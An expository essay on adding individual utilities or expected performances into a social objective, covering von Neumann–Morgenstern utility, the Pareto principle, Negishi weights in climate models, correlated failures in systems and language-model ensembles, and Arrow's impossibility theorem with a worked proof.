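# Adding up individual utilities or expected performances into a social objective, and whether the sum is coherent

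## What is being added up, and what "coherent" can mean

Many decisions produce one outcome that several people, or several parts of a system, have to share. A town builds one bridge for everyone who crosses the river, and the operator of a power grid runs one schedule for hundreds of generators. A common way to judge such a decision is to give each member of the group a number for how well it does under each option, add the numbers, and pick the option with the largest total. Utilitarian philosophers proposed this total as the test of right action, and economists later used it to argue about taxes. Engineers use similar totals as objectives for systems with many components. Social choice theory studies which ways of combining individual evaluations into a collective one are coherent. Its account of what each agent's numbers mean comes from decision theory, the study of how a single agent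 should choose. An agent may be a person, a firm or a machine with a task.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat must choose one option for all three of them. Each person has a utility for each option, which here means a number for how good the option is according to that person's own preferences.

| Option | Ann | Bob | Cat | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| y | 6 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| z | 0 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
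| w | −10 | 3 | 4 | −3 |

Option y has the highest sum, narrowly ahead of x, and z is third. Option w is worse than z for everyone, so the choice is among x, y and z.

### What the numbers mean

How much information the figures carry depends on how one reads them. As ordinal utilities, they record only a ranking. Ann's 10, 6 and 0 then mean only that she prefers x to y and y to z, and 1,000, 999 and 0 would represent the same ranking. If we instead give everyone's best, middle and worst options 2, 1 and 0, we lose no ordinal information, but x, y and z now all total 3. The lead that y had in the table therefore came entirely from something beyond the rankings.

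The standard way to make the utility numbers carry more information comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). EconPort's *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory* explains that earlier work had assigned utility to amounts of wealth, whereas they assigned it to lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with the probability of each. If Ann can choose between y for certain and a lottery that yields x with probability p and z otherwise, she takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and y when p is close to 0. At some value of p in between, she is indifferent. If that value is 0.6, and x has utility 10 and z has utility 0, then the utility of y must be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, the figure in the table. Similarly, Bob's 4 for z means that he is indifferent between z for certain and a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of y and a 60 per cent chance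 of x.

On the lottery side, the sum is an expected value. A lottery that yields outcome o₁ with probability p₁, o₂ with probability p₂ and so on has expected utility p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Preferences fit this pattern only if the agent can rank all lotteries without cycles, the ranking does not jump when probabilities change slightly, and mixing two lotteries with the same third one does not reverse their order. Given axioms of this sort, the textbook *Game Theory* (2013) proves that a von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility represents the preferences, and that it is unique up to a positive affine transformation. If u represents Ann's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a and any b, so the unit and the zero are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

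The ratio between two differences in utility stays the same when the unit and zero change. Moving from y to z lowers Ann's utility by one and a half times as much as moving from x to y, on every vNM scale she could have. This tells us more than a ranking would, but only about Ann, since nothing in the procedure compares her with Bob. The encyclopedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* also states that the numbers are cardinal (their differences mean something) only in the context of lotteries, because they are linear in the lotteries' probabilities. If Ann were more cautious and wanted an 80 per cent chance of x before she would give up a guaranteed y, her figure for y would rise to 8 and the sum for y to 18, even if she enjoyed y no more than before.

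The Pareto principle guides group decisions without comparing or adding people's utilities. It requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking must do so too. Everyone prefers z to w, so z must rank above w. The principle doesn't rank any pair among x, y and z, because people disagree about each pair. Such disagreement is usual. Suzumura (2002), in the *Introduction* to the *Handbook of Social Choice and Welfare*, observes that nearly every economic policy favours some people and harms others. The "ex ante" version applies the principle to lotteries, before chance has settled the outcome. An equal chance of x, y and z gives Ann, Bob and Cat expected utilities of about 5.3, 4.7 and 5. All three prefer this lottery to w, so the social ranking must too.

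### Preferences, well-being and scores

A number for "how well Ann does" might measure how strongly she prefers an option, how well her life goes under it, or how she scores on a test someone else set. People have called each of these "utility" and added it up across individuals.

Some economists had used "utility" for both desiredness and satisfaction. In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), the economist A. C. Pigou objected to this and kept the word for satisfaction. He pointed out that satisfying a desire does not always yield satisfaction in proportion to the desire's intensity, because people make mistakes about what will please them. Even without mistakes, he added, citing the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, the pull of a pleasure on the will is a poor measure of how great the pleasure is. The vNM numbers in the table belong with desiredness, since they summarise what Ann would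 choose. Inferring how well off she is from them requires a further argument.

People also have preferences about things that never directly affect them. Kenneth Arrow distinguished a person's tastes, which concern their own consumption, from their values, which also include general standards of equity. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), he gives the example of someone who dislikes factory smoke over his grounds and also dislikes the existence of heathenism in Central Africa. The two dislikes are formally the same kind of thing, so counting only the first requires a value judgment about which preferences are relevant, made before anything is added. A sum of preference strengths includes the second dislike unless somebody removes it, while a sum of well-being would presumably leave it out unless it makes the man miserable.

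Scores on an assigned performance measure are in some ways the easiest to add. In 1881 the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth posed the problem of distributing a fixed quantity of fuel among engines of differing efficiency to get the most total energy. Every engine's output is measured in energy, so the outputs can be added directly. When an output is uncertain, the engine's expected performance, the probability-weighted average of its score, can be added instead. An engine that delivers 100 units with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails contributes 90 units. But if a designer scores one component by energy and another by punctuality, the scores have no common unit until the designer decides how much energy a minute is worth. Because engines have no preferences about how much they produce, a total of their scores matters only so far as the measures capture what the designer wanted from the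 system.

In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth used the engines to illustrate how to distribute means among people. The illustration works only if pleasure, like energy, can be measured in the same unit for everybody, and much of the history of the subject is an argument about that assumption.

### From Bentham's sum to Arrow's question

Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), held that a community is a fictitious body and that its interest is "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it". He took an individual's interest to be the sum of their pleasures minus the sum of their pains. Edgeworth proposed a unit for these sums, the smallest increment of pleasure that a person can perceive. He treated all such increments as equal and stipulated that anyone who feels one unit of intensity for one unit of time is to "count for one".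 A census could count the people and a clock could measure the durations, but he admitted that intensity was harder to measure and that the equality of just-perceivable increments was a first principle that nobody could prove. If some people have a greater capacity for happiness, Edgeworth's largest total may require giving them more than an equal share. A recent rereading, *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), puts these differing capacities at the centre of his project, which drew on psychophysics (the measurement of sensation) and evolutionary biology. Pigou carried the utilitarian tradition into the twentieth century and built welfare economics, the branch of economics that evaluates policies, on the assumption that one can add different people's utilities.

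Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, attacked that assumption. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, they can ask A or watch A choose. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, Robbins argued, they can't settle it by asking or observing, so the comparison is a convention or an ethical judgment and has no place in science. He accepted the convention that people have equal capacities, and his 1938 comment *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* described the practical implications of the dispute as very slender. Economists nonetheless spent the following years trying to do without comparable utilities. Abram Bergson in 1938 and Paul Samuelson in 1947 replaced the sum with a social welfare function, which ranks states of the economy according to some ethical belief.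 Suzumura recounts that Samuelson would accept anyone's belief, whether a benevolent despot's or a complete egoist's, so long as it gave a definite and transitive ranking. Arrow wanted to know where such a ranking could come from. In 1950 he asked whether any rule could turn all the individuals' rankings, whatever they were, into a social ranking as consistent as a rational individual's, and he proved that no rule can do this under a few mild-looking conditions.

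### Three senses of "coherent"

Robbins doubted that the sum meant anything, Arrow asked whether a collective ranking could avoid contradicting itself, and Bentham's formula may be true only because he defined it that way. Resolving one of these concerns does not resolve the others.

A sum is *meaningful* if the ranking it gives stays the same whenever we replace the numbers with others that represent the same facts equally well. Sums of energy are meaningful because switching from joules to calories rescales every engine's output by the same factor, which preserves the order of the totals. Sums of separate vNM utilities don't meet this standard unless something ties Ann's unit to Bob's and Cat's. Ann's preferences are represented equally well if we double her numbers, but then x beats y by 25 to 22, so y's win in the table depends on the choice of units.

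A social ranking is *consistent* if it is complete and transitive (whenever it places x above y and y above z, it places x above z) and also satisfies, for lotteries, the axioms that vNM theory applies to one person's preferences. Majority voting can violate transitivity, as the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. Ann and Cat prefer x to y, Ann and Bob prefer y to z, and Bob and Cat prefer z to x, so each option loses to another by two votes to one. Ranking options by their sums can't produce a cycle like this, because the order of numbers is transitive. Sums are also consistent for lotteries. If a fair coin decides between x and z, the average of the two sums is 14.5, and Ann's, Bob's and Cat's expected utilities of 5, 2 and 7.5 also add up to 14.5. The two calculations agree for any lottery, provided that everyone uses the same probabilities. But any column of numbers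 gives a consistent ranking, even if the numbers mean nothing. It is much harder to find out whether consistency and the Pareto principle together allow anything other than a sum.

A claim about the sum is *informative* if it could have been false. "Maximise the sum of the members' interests and you maximise the interest of the community" could not be false if "the interest of the community" is merely Bentham's shorthand for that sum. The claim becomes substantive once the good of the community has some other description to check the total against, such as the output of a factory or the survival of a team. Baujard (2009), in *Collective Interest vs. Individual Interest in Bentham's Felicific Calculus*, identifies two readings of Bentham's principle that only individual utilities count in social welfare. On one, someone calculates social welfare from individual utilities. On the other, social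 welfare is at its maximum if and only if individual utilities are at theirs. Baujard argues that the two are likely to conflict, and they do in the table. Ann's utility is highest at x, Bob's at y and Cat's at z, and the option with the largest sum leaves Cat with 0.

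## When maximising the sum is true by definition

An engineer can apply Bentham's approach to a system of machines. She gives each agent a score, defines the system's performance G as the sum of the scores, and concludes that expected G is highest when the sum of the agents' expected performances is highest. Her conclusion is correct, but it may be true only because of how she defined G. In that case, we learn nothing from it about whether the system does what it was built to do.

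### An identity about averages

Write s₁, …, sₙ for the agents' scores, p(ω) for the probability of each way ω that things could turn out, and E for the expected value. If G = s₁ + … + sₙ, then

E[G] = Σ p(ω) [s₁(ω) + … + sₙ(ω)]

= Σ p(ω) s₁(ω) + … + Σ p(ω) sₙ(ω) = E[s₁] + … + E[sₙ],

where each Σ runs over all the ways ω. The second line only regroups the terms of the first, and the regrouping works whether or not the agents' successes are related. Take two of Edgeworth's engines, each of which delivers 100 units with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing. If they fail independently, they deliver 200 units with probability 0.81 and 100 with probability 0.18, which averages 180. If one shared fault stops them both, they deliver 200 with probability 0.9, which again averages 180. A total breakdown is ten times as likely in the second case, but the average is the same.

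Linearity of expectation lets a designer estimate E[G] one agent at a time, without knowing how the agents' failures depend on each other. It doesn't support the premise that G is the sum of the scores, or show that the average of G is the right objective. Someone especially worried about a total breakdown may want a rule that is not linear in the scores.

### A system with its own measure

Suppose instead that somebody measures G directly. A system has two components, each of which works with probability 1/2 and scores 1 when it works, so the expected performances sum to 1 in every case below.

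| | Failures independent | Failures coincide | Exactly one always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected performances | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability that the system works, if it needs both | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Probability that the system works, if it needs only one | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

The sum stays the same while the system's reliability ranges from 0 to 1. In each column the last two rows add up to 1, because the probability that both components work plus the probability that at least one works always equals the sum of the two separate probabilities. The sum therefore fixes the total of the last two rows, but how that total is split between the two kinds of system depends on the correlation between the components.

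Reliability engineers know the general version. For two components that each work with probability R, PTC's *Product Rule* gives R² when the system needs both and 2R − R² when either will do, if failures are independent. If the components always fail together, both probabilities are R. TU Berlin's *System Reliability* notes that independence is a modelling assumption, that components on the same power supply violate it, and that the standard formulas are then too optimistic. That is right when either component will do, but when the system needs both, shared failures make the formula too pessimistic, as the rise from 1/4 to 1/2 in the table shows.

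Maximising the sum can also lead to the worse of two designs. Suppose a system needs two components to work, and they fail independently. In the first design the components work with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, and in the second each works with probability 0.55. The first design has the larger sum, 1.2 against 1.1, but it works only 27 per cent of the time, while the second works about 30 per cent of the time.

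Groups of language models that vote on an answer make good test cases because one can check whether the majority was right. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models each answered about 82 per cent of questions correctly. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91 per cent of the time. It was right 82.93 per cent of the time, because the models tended to fail on the same questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a worse result for fifteen models. The majority scored 0.843 and the best single model scored 0.905, although for 98.4 per cent of the items at least one model had the right answer. Each extra model increased the sum of scores, but the best model alone did better than the majority vote.

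Voting can work well when models fail on different cases. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a vote masked 36 of the 37 failures by single models. The two models that failed did so on different substances, but with only seven substances in the test, the probability of no overlap by chance was 4/7.

### Weights that fit any efficient choice

Someone who accepts all this might still make the weaker claim that a well-run group maximises *some* weighted sum of its members' expected utilities. Under one common condition, this adds almost nothing to the claim that the group doesn't pass up options that would make some members better off and none worse off, even though it sounds like a description of how the group chooses.

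We can plot every pair of expected utilities that the group can attain, with Ann's on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical. The condition is that this set of points is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Lotteries guarantee this, since taking one option with probability p and another otherwise gives a point on the line between them. At a Pareto-efficient point e, nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, so the quarter of the graph above and to the right of e, where both people would be better off, contains no attainable points. The attainable set and that quarter are both convex and don't overlap, so a straight line through e can separate them.

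The edge of the ruler is a line on which a × (Ann's utility) + b × (Bob's utility) is constant. Neither a nor b can be negative, because the ruler would then cut into the empty quarter. Every attainable point lies on the edge or on the near side, so none has a larger weighted sum than e. With more people, the edge becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart, and mathematicians call it a supporting hyperplane. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) gives the same argument in a few lines of algebra for policies judged by two welfare measures.

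The weights come from the slope of the ruler, which we place only after choosing e. In the example of Ann, Bob and Cat, option y wins with equal weights. Doubling Ann's weight has the same effect as doubling her numbers, and x wins. If we double Cat's weight instead, z wins with 24, against 20 for x and 16 for y. Only w can never win, because everyone prefers z. So if we learn that the three of them maximised a weighted sum, we learn only that they didn't choose w.

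Without lotteries the claim has more content. Add an option v that gives each person 4. None of x, y and z is better than v for all three people, so v is efficient among the options that are certain. But an equal chance of x, y and z gives each person an expected utility above 4. So for any weights, at least one of x, y and z has a larger weighted sum than v. A group that chose v, perhaps to spare each person their worst outcome among x, y and z, would not be maximising any weighted sum.

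The converse of the ruler argument can fail when someone's weight is zero. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, give the example of a weight of 1 for one person and 0 for the other. Every option that is best for the first person then maximises the sum, including options that needlessly hurt the second. Strictly positive weights rule this out, but they miss some efficient points. Che and colleagues prove that finding all the efficient points and no others takes several rounds: the first maximises one weighted sum, the second maximises another among the options that tied, and so on, with positive weights for everyone in the last round. Harsanyi's theorem, the subject of a later section, is a much stronger result because a single set of weights must apply to every choice the group might face.

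### Negishi weights

Climate economists derive weights from an outcome in this way. Their integrated assessment models combine models of the economy and the climate to find the path of emission cuts that gives the greatest total welfare. The models assume that an extra dollar adds less to welfare the richer its recipient. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) explains why this causes a problem in models with several regions. Moving a dollar from a rich region to a poor one raises the unweighted sum, so the best path includes equalising incomes across the world.

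Modellers who wanted advice about carbon and thought such transfers politically impossible prevented this with weights named after the economist Takashi Negishi. He had proved in 1960 that the outcome of a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of utilities if each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility, the welfare that one more dollar would bring them. As Stanton describes the procedure, the modeller first runs the model without weights and without trade or transfers between regions, records each region's marginal utility in each period, and then runs the model again with the inverses as weights.

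If welfare is the logarithm of consumption, a common choice, marginal utility is 1 divided by consumption, so the weight is proportional to consumption. The welfare of someone who consumes $50,000 a year then counts ten times as much as that of someone who consumes $5,000. An extra dollar adds the same amount to the weighted total whoever gets it, so no transfer can improve the total. Stanton writes that the weights "freeze the current distribution of income".

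Klaus Keller and colleagues justified the weights by writing that without them the far larger problem of underdevelopment would overwhelm the problem of climate change, and Alan Manne described them as each region's "dollar voting rights". William Nordhaus, who built the widely used RICE model, defended them on the grounds that the maximisation computes what competitive markets would produce, not what a world planner ought to do. This is a fair defence of the computation, but it leaves no reason to call the resulting carbon price best for the world. Stanton also notes that the models are inconsistent. They keep the diminishing value of money when they compare generations, where it counts against spending now on behalf of richer descendants, but cancel it when they compare regions.

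Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, measured how much this matters. He gave every person equal weight and made the ban on transfers an explicit constraint in the model, instead of building it into the weights. With one carbon price for the whole world, the best price for 2025 was about 15 per cent higher than with Negishi weights. When he allowed richer regions to have higher prices than poorer ones, cumulative emissions were 21 per cent lower. Theory alone doesn't determine whether the uniform price rises or falls. In the simulations, it rises mainly because of Africa, the poorest region, which has the highest marginal damages and the fastest population growth, and whose people receive the least weight under Negishi weighting.

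### Counting the same benefit twice

Weights can also enter through the utilities themselves. Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, imagines a couple, Alice and Bob, who could rent a larger flat for an extra $250 a month. Alice would pay $100 for a study and Bob would pay $100 for a lounge. Each would also pay $50 for the other to have their room. An analyst who asks what the flat is worth to each of them gets $150 from both, adds these to make $300 and recommends renting it. But if they split the extra rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them and also regrets the other's loss, so both are worse off. The analyst counted the pleasure each takes in the other's room but not the pain each feels at the other's rent.

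Bergstrom concludes that analysts should add up private valuations when people's concern for others respects what those others want for themselves. A project whose private valuations add up to more than its cost can always be financed so that everyone gains. Some projects that fail this test could also benefit everyone, because a person may willingly give something up for someone they care about. The valuations left out of the sum can be large. He cites a survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest in which people in Greensboro said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for all of North Carolina as to reduce it for themselves alone.

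*A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* models the problem in general. It writes xⱼ for how well person j's own life goes and wᵢⱼ for how much person i cares about j, with wᵢᵢ = 1. Person i then tries to maximise uᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ. Adding these caring utilities over all i multiplies each xⱼ by the total care for j, including j's own. Alice and Bob each get a multiplier of 1.5, so once the rent is included, the total has the same sign as the sum of their private gains. But a person without friends or family counts for less than a popular one, and such unequal multipliers can give the total the wrong sign. In the *Primer*'s example, a toy is worth 10 to a child and costs each of two parents 9. The parents care about the child as much as about themselves, and not about each other. Personal utilities sum to 10 − 9 − 9 = −8, but the child counts three times in the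 sum of caring utilities, which is 30 − 9 − 9 = +12.

The economist Paul Milgrom argued that people's concern for others should be removed from their utilities before the utilities are added. Michael Hanemann replied that a valuation based on altruism is as legitimate as any other. In the toy example, each parent gains 1 by their own valuation and the child gains 10, so all three favour the purchase, and the Pareto principle requires society to favour it too. A sum of personal utilities, which leaves out the parents' concern for the child, goes against this unanimous preference.

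Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, replaces the Pareto principle with "individual sovereignty": if two lotteries differ only in what happens to one person, society must rank them as that person does. He also assumes that society's preferences satisfy the vNM axioms and that nobody cares how their own outcome is correlated with other people's. Social utility is then a weighted sum of self-regarding utilities, and people's feelings about each other can affect only the weights. Eden and Piacquadio (2025), in *The Ethical Mirror*, keep the Pareto principle and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Society's ranking must closely follow people's ethical views, and society must be paternalistic if people are paternalistic about each other's choices. What belongs in the sum therefore depends on which principle one would rather give up.

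The same problem arises with engineered agents when designers score each one on the system's result. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) describes a cooperative setting in which every agent receives the same reward, as in traffic control or the scheduling of electricity generators. If that reward is G, the sum over n agents is nG, so maximising the sum maximises G by definition, whatever G is, even for the system that needs both of its components. With ten times as many agents, the sum is ten times as large even if the system performs no better. If each agent's score is its own output plus G, the sum is total output plus nG, so the weight on the common result grows with the number of agents.

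*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* avoids this by separating the social objective from the agents' private utilities. A "world utility" G is given from the start, and the designer chooses each agent's private utility so that agents who do well on their own measures bring G close to its maximum. The designer doesn't need to add up the private utilities. A later section discusses whether agents pursuing them separately would achieve this.

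### A score for a simulated society

*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) looks for the set of written rules under which a society of language-model agents does best, which required defining what it means for the whole society to do well. Six agents, split into two teams on a small grid, gathered resources for two building projects over 40 turns. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" eliminated the agent that had contributed least.

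Kumar and colleagues rejected the obvious measure, total resources delivered, because it doesn't penalise a society in which one agent does all the work, leaves out eliminations, and counts resources gained by coercion the same as any others. Their own score is 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival rate − 0.2 × conflict, with a floor at zero. This is still a weighted sum, but of features of the society instead of the agents' individual results.

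The reasons are good ones, but the score answers only some of them. Productivity means progress on the projects, and no term records how evenly the agents shared the work, so a society of one worker and five idlers loses nothing for it. The designers also stipulated that the society fails if all the survivors come from one team, and the formula has no term for that either. In the experiment, productivity alone would have ranked the four sets of rules in the same order as the score did:

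| Rules | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| "Helpful, harmless, honest" | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by a language model | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Found by evolutionary search | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

Kumar and colleagues varied the three coefficients and found that the evolved rules beat the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules, which beat the adversarial ones, in all 27 combinations. No positive coefficients could have reversed this order, because each of these sets of rules does at least as well as the next on every component. The coefficients could change the order only of the two middle rows, where the more productive society also had more conflict. It would rank below the other only if the penalty for conflict were more than 2.3 times the reward for productivity.

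### A test

"Maximise the sum" is a substantive claim about a group or system if an option could conceivably have the largest sum and still give a worse result than some alternative. The claim is true if no such option is available. Checking whether the claim is substantive requires a description of a good result that doesn't mention the members' scores or their total, and scores and weights that are fixed before anyone looks at which option they favour. For a society, the description has to be ethical, such as a list of conditions that any acceptable social ranking must meet. Arrow and Harsanyi both began from such lists.

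For a machine, we can measure G with a meter. Suppose Edgeworth's two engines drive a mill through a belt that can carry at most 150 units, and let G be the energy that reaches the mill. If the engines fail independently, their expected outputs still sum to 180, but the mill receives an average of only 0.81 × 150 + 0.18 × 100 = 139.5, where 0.81 is the probability that both engines run and 0.18 the probability that only one does. Two smaller engines that never fail and deliver 75 units each have a sum of 150, all of which reaches the mill. Ranking the pairs by their sums therefore favours the larger engines, even though the smaller ones deliver more energy to the mill. If the belt can carry 200 units, the larger engines deliver an average of 180 to the mill, and the ranking is correct.

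## Arrow's theorem and the limits of rankings

Ann, Bob and Cat could avoid comparing their utilities by voting. From best to worst, Ann ranks the options x, y, z, w, Bob ranks them y, z, w, x, and Cat ranks them z, x, w, y. Majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, and because of this cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose which of the three wins. If the group votes first between x and y and then between the winner and z, z wins. If it starts with y against z, x wins, and if it starts with z against x, y wins.

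From Condorcet's time to the 1940s, the few people who worked on this problem examined one voting rule at a time. Arrow instead listed the properties he wanted a rule to have and asked which rules have all of them.

### Arrow's conditions

An aggregation rule in Arrow's sense takes one ranking from each person, possibly with ties, and returns a social ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their now standard form:

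- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Social ordering.* The result is always complete and transitive, though it may contain ties.
- *Pareto.* If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the social ranking puts it strictly higher.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).* If each person ranks x against y in the same way in two situations, the social ranking of x against y is the same in both, whatever else has changed.
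- *Non-dictatorship.* There is no person whose strict preferences the social ranking follows in every situation, whatever the others prefer.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule for a finite group satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three options. Majority voting satisfies all five when there are two options and fails only social ordering when there are three.

Arrow described the conditions as value judgments. He wanted an unrestricted domain because a group may have to adopt its rule before it knows what its members prefer. Even with three people and three options, the rule must cover 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 combinations, because each person can rank the options in 13 ways if ties are allowed. He defended transitivity partly by arguing that a group's choice should not depend on the order in which it compares the options, as it does when Ann, Bob and Cat vote on one pair at a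 time.

### A proof

The shortest way to prove the theorem is to take any rule that satisfies the other four conditions and identify its dictator. The proof below follows *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005).

Suppose each person ranks y either first or last. The social ranking must then also put y first or last, even if people are evenly split. If it didn't, there would be two other options, x and z, with x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z. Now suppose everyone moves z above x and leaves y where it is. Unrestricted domain guarantees that the rule still gives a result. Because y is at one end of every ranking, nobody has changed how they compare x with y or y with z. By IIA, x is still socially at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, so by transitivity x is at least as high as z. But everyone now prefers z to x, so Pareto requires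 z to be higher than x, which is a contradiction.

Next, suppose everyone starts with y at the bottom. By Pareto, y is also at the bottom of the social ranking. People then move y to the top of their rankings one at a time, changing nothing else. Once everyone has moved it, y is at the top of the social ranking, again by Pareto. At every stage y is at one end of each person's ranking, so it is never in the middle of the social ranking, and a single person's move must take it from the bottom to the top. We call this person the pivot.

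The pivot is a dictator over any two options other than y. Take x and z, and suppose that the pivot prefers x to z. Consider these rankings:

| People who moved y before the pivot | The pivot | People who had not yet moved y |
|---|---|---|
| y at the top, x and z in any order | x, then y, then z | x and z in any order, y at the bottom |

Everyone here compares x with y as they did just before the pivot's move, when y was at the bottom of the social ranking, so by IIA x is socially above y. Everyone compares y with z as they did just after the move, when y was at the top, so by IIA y is socially above z. By transitivity, x is socially above z. This holds however the other people rank x against z, and by IIA it makes no difference where anyone puts y. So whenever the pivot prefers x to z, x is also above z in the social ranking.

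That leaves the pairs that include y, such as x and y. If we repeat the argument with z in place of y, we find someone who is a dictator over every pair that doesn't include z, and therefore over x and y. But the pivot reversed the social ranking of x and y by moving y while everyone else's rankings stayed the same. That would have been impossible if anyone else were the dictator over this pair, so the dictator is the pivot. The same reasoning covers every other pair that includes y, so the pivot is a dictator over all pairs and the rule violates non-dictatorship.

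Majority voting avoids a dictator by giving up transitivity at exactly one point in this proof. Let Bob be the person who moved y first, Ann the pivot and Cat the person who had not yet moved it, and let Bob and Cat both prefer z to x. In the table, Bob then ranks the options y, z, x; Ann ranks them x, y, z; and Cat ranks them z, x, y, as in the example. The majority puts x above y and y above z, so a transitive ranking would have to put x above z, as Ann does. But the majority puts z above x, as Bob and Cat do. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) describes recent proofs, by D'Antoni and by Livson and Prokopenko, that any rule that satisfies Pareto, IIA and non-dictatorship produces a cycle for some combination of rankings.

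### Sums of utilities and sums of ranks

Arrow's theorem does not apply to a sum of comparable utilities, because the sum depends on more than people's rankings. If Ann's utility for y falls from 6 to 4, nobody's ranking changes, but y's total drops from 16 to 14 and x wins with 15. The sum would satisfy all of Arrow's conditions if we restated them for tables of utilities instead of lists of rankings. It gives a complete and transitive ranking for any table, agrees with unanimous preferences, and orders x and y using only people's utilities for x and y. Nobody is a dictator, because the others can always outweigh one person if their utilities for the two options differ enough.

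All this assumes that a unit of utility means the same for Ann as for Bob. Arrow thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense, and he restated his theorem as a result about what is possible "if we exclude the possibility of interpersonal comparisons of utility". The next section shows that the impossibility returns when people have vNM utilities but their scales can't be compared.

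An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia, similar to one of Samuelson's, shows what rankings leave out. Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and we can move a little money from Peter to Paul. Paul favours the transfer and Peter opposes it, and their preferences would be the same if Paul were rich and Peter poor. A rule based only on the pattern of preferences therefore has to treat the two transfers alike. IIA by itself doesn't require this, since the two transfers are different pairs of options. The sum of utilities can rise when the money goes to the poor man and fall when it goes to the rich one, provided that money matters more to people who have less of it.

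There are also sums that use only rankings, and Arrow's theorem does apply to these. Borda proposed the best known of them in the eighteenth century. Each person gives 0 points to their worst option, 1 to the next and so on upwards, and the option with the most points wins. Here are the points from Ann, Bob and Cat, in that order:

| Option | Without w | With w |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 | 3 + 0 + 2 = 5 |
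| y | 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 | 2 + 3 + 0 = 5 |
| z | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| w | | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |

Adding w breaks the tie and makes z the winner, although everyone prefers z to w and nobody has changed how they rank x, y and z. Each option gains a point from every person who ranks it above w. All three people rank z above w, but Bob ranks x below w and Cat ranks y below w.

Strictly speaking, IIA compares two sets of preferences over the same options, and the violation appears in that form too. If everyone had ranked w last of the four options, x, y and z would have tied at 6. Moving w up in Bob's and Cat's rankings puts z ahead of x, even though nobody has changed how they rank z against x.

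One defence of the Borda count is that the position of a third option is evidence of how strong a preference is. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) describes an electorate in which 60 per cent rank three candidates A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, but B wins the Borda count. The minority puts C between B and A, which may or may not mean that it cares more about the difference between them than the majority does. In our example, Ann loses 10 units of utility in the step from z down to w and Bob loses only 1, but the Borda count gives both steps one point. It elects z, which has the smallest sum of utilities of the three serious candidates.

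The count also rewards dishonesty. If Ann, who likes z least of those three, falsely ranks it below w, z loses a point and all three tie at 5.

Borda points can be counted once over every conceivable option, or recounted over only the available ones. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) discusses Amartya Sen's comparison of these "broad" and "narrow" versions. The broad version gives a transitive ranking but violates IIA. Under the narrow version, preferences about unavailable options have no effect, but the group's choices can be inconsistent. The group chooses z when all four options are available, but chooses y, by two points to one, when only y and z are. No single ranking of the options could produce both choices.

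### Is independence worth keeping?

A sum of ranks fails only IIA among Arrow's conditions, so how much the theorem counts against it depends on whether IIA is reasonable. Arrow's best-known argument for IIA is that if a candidate dies after people have voted, officials should strike the name from every ballot and count what remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this example doesn't quite fit, because the candidate's death changes the available options but not the preferences, whereas IIA concerns a change in preferences.

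He also gave a moral argument. Suppose everyone accepts a division in which wine-lovers get more wine and less bread than abstainers, and then all the wine is lost. Arrow thought the wine-lovers had no claim to extra bread, because tastes for unattainable things should not affect a choice among attainable ones. This seems right about the wine, but IIA also excludes information about attainable options. Gerry Mackie gives the example of the 2000 US presidential election. Ralph Nader was on the ballot with George W. Bush and Al Gore, so voters' opinions of him were as observable as their opinions of the other two, but IIA forbids using their opinions of Nader to rank Gore against Bush.

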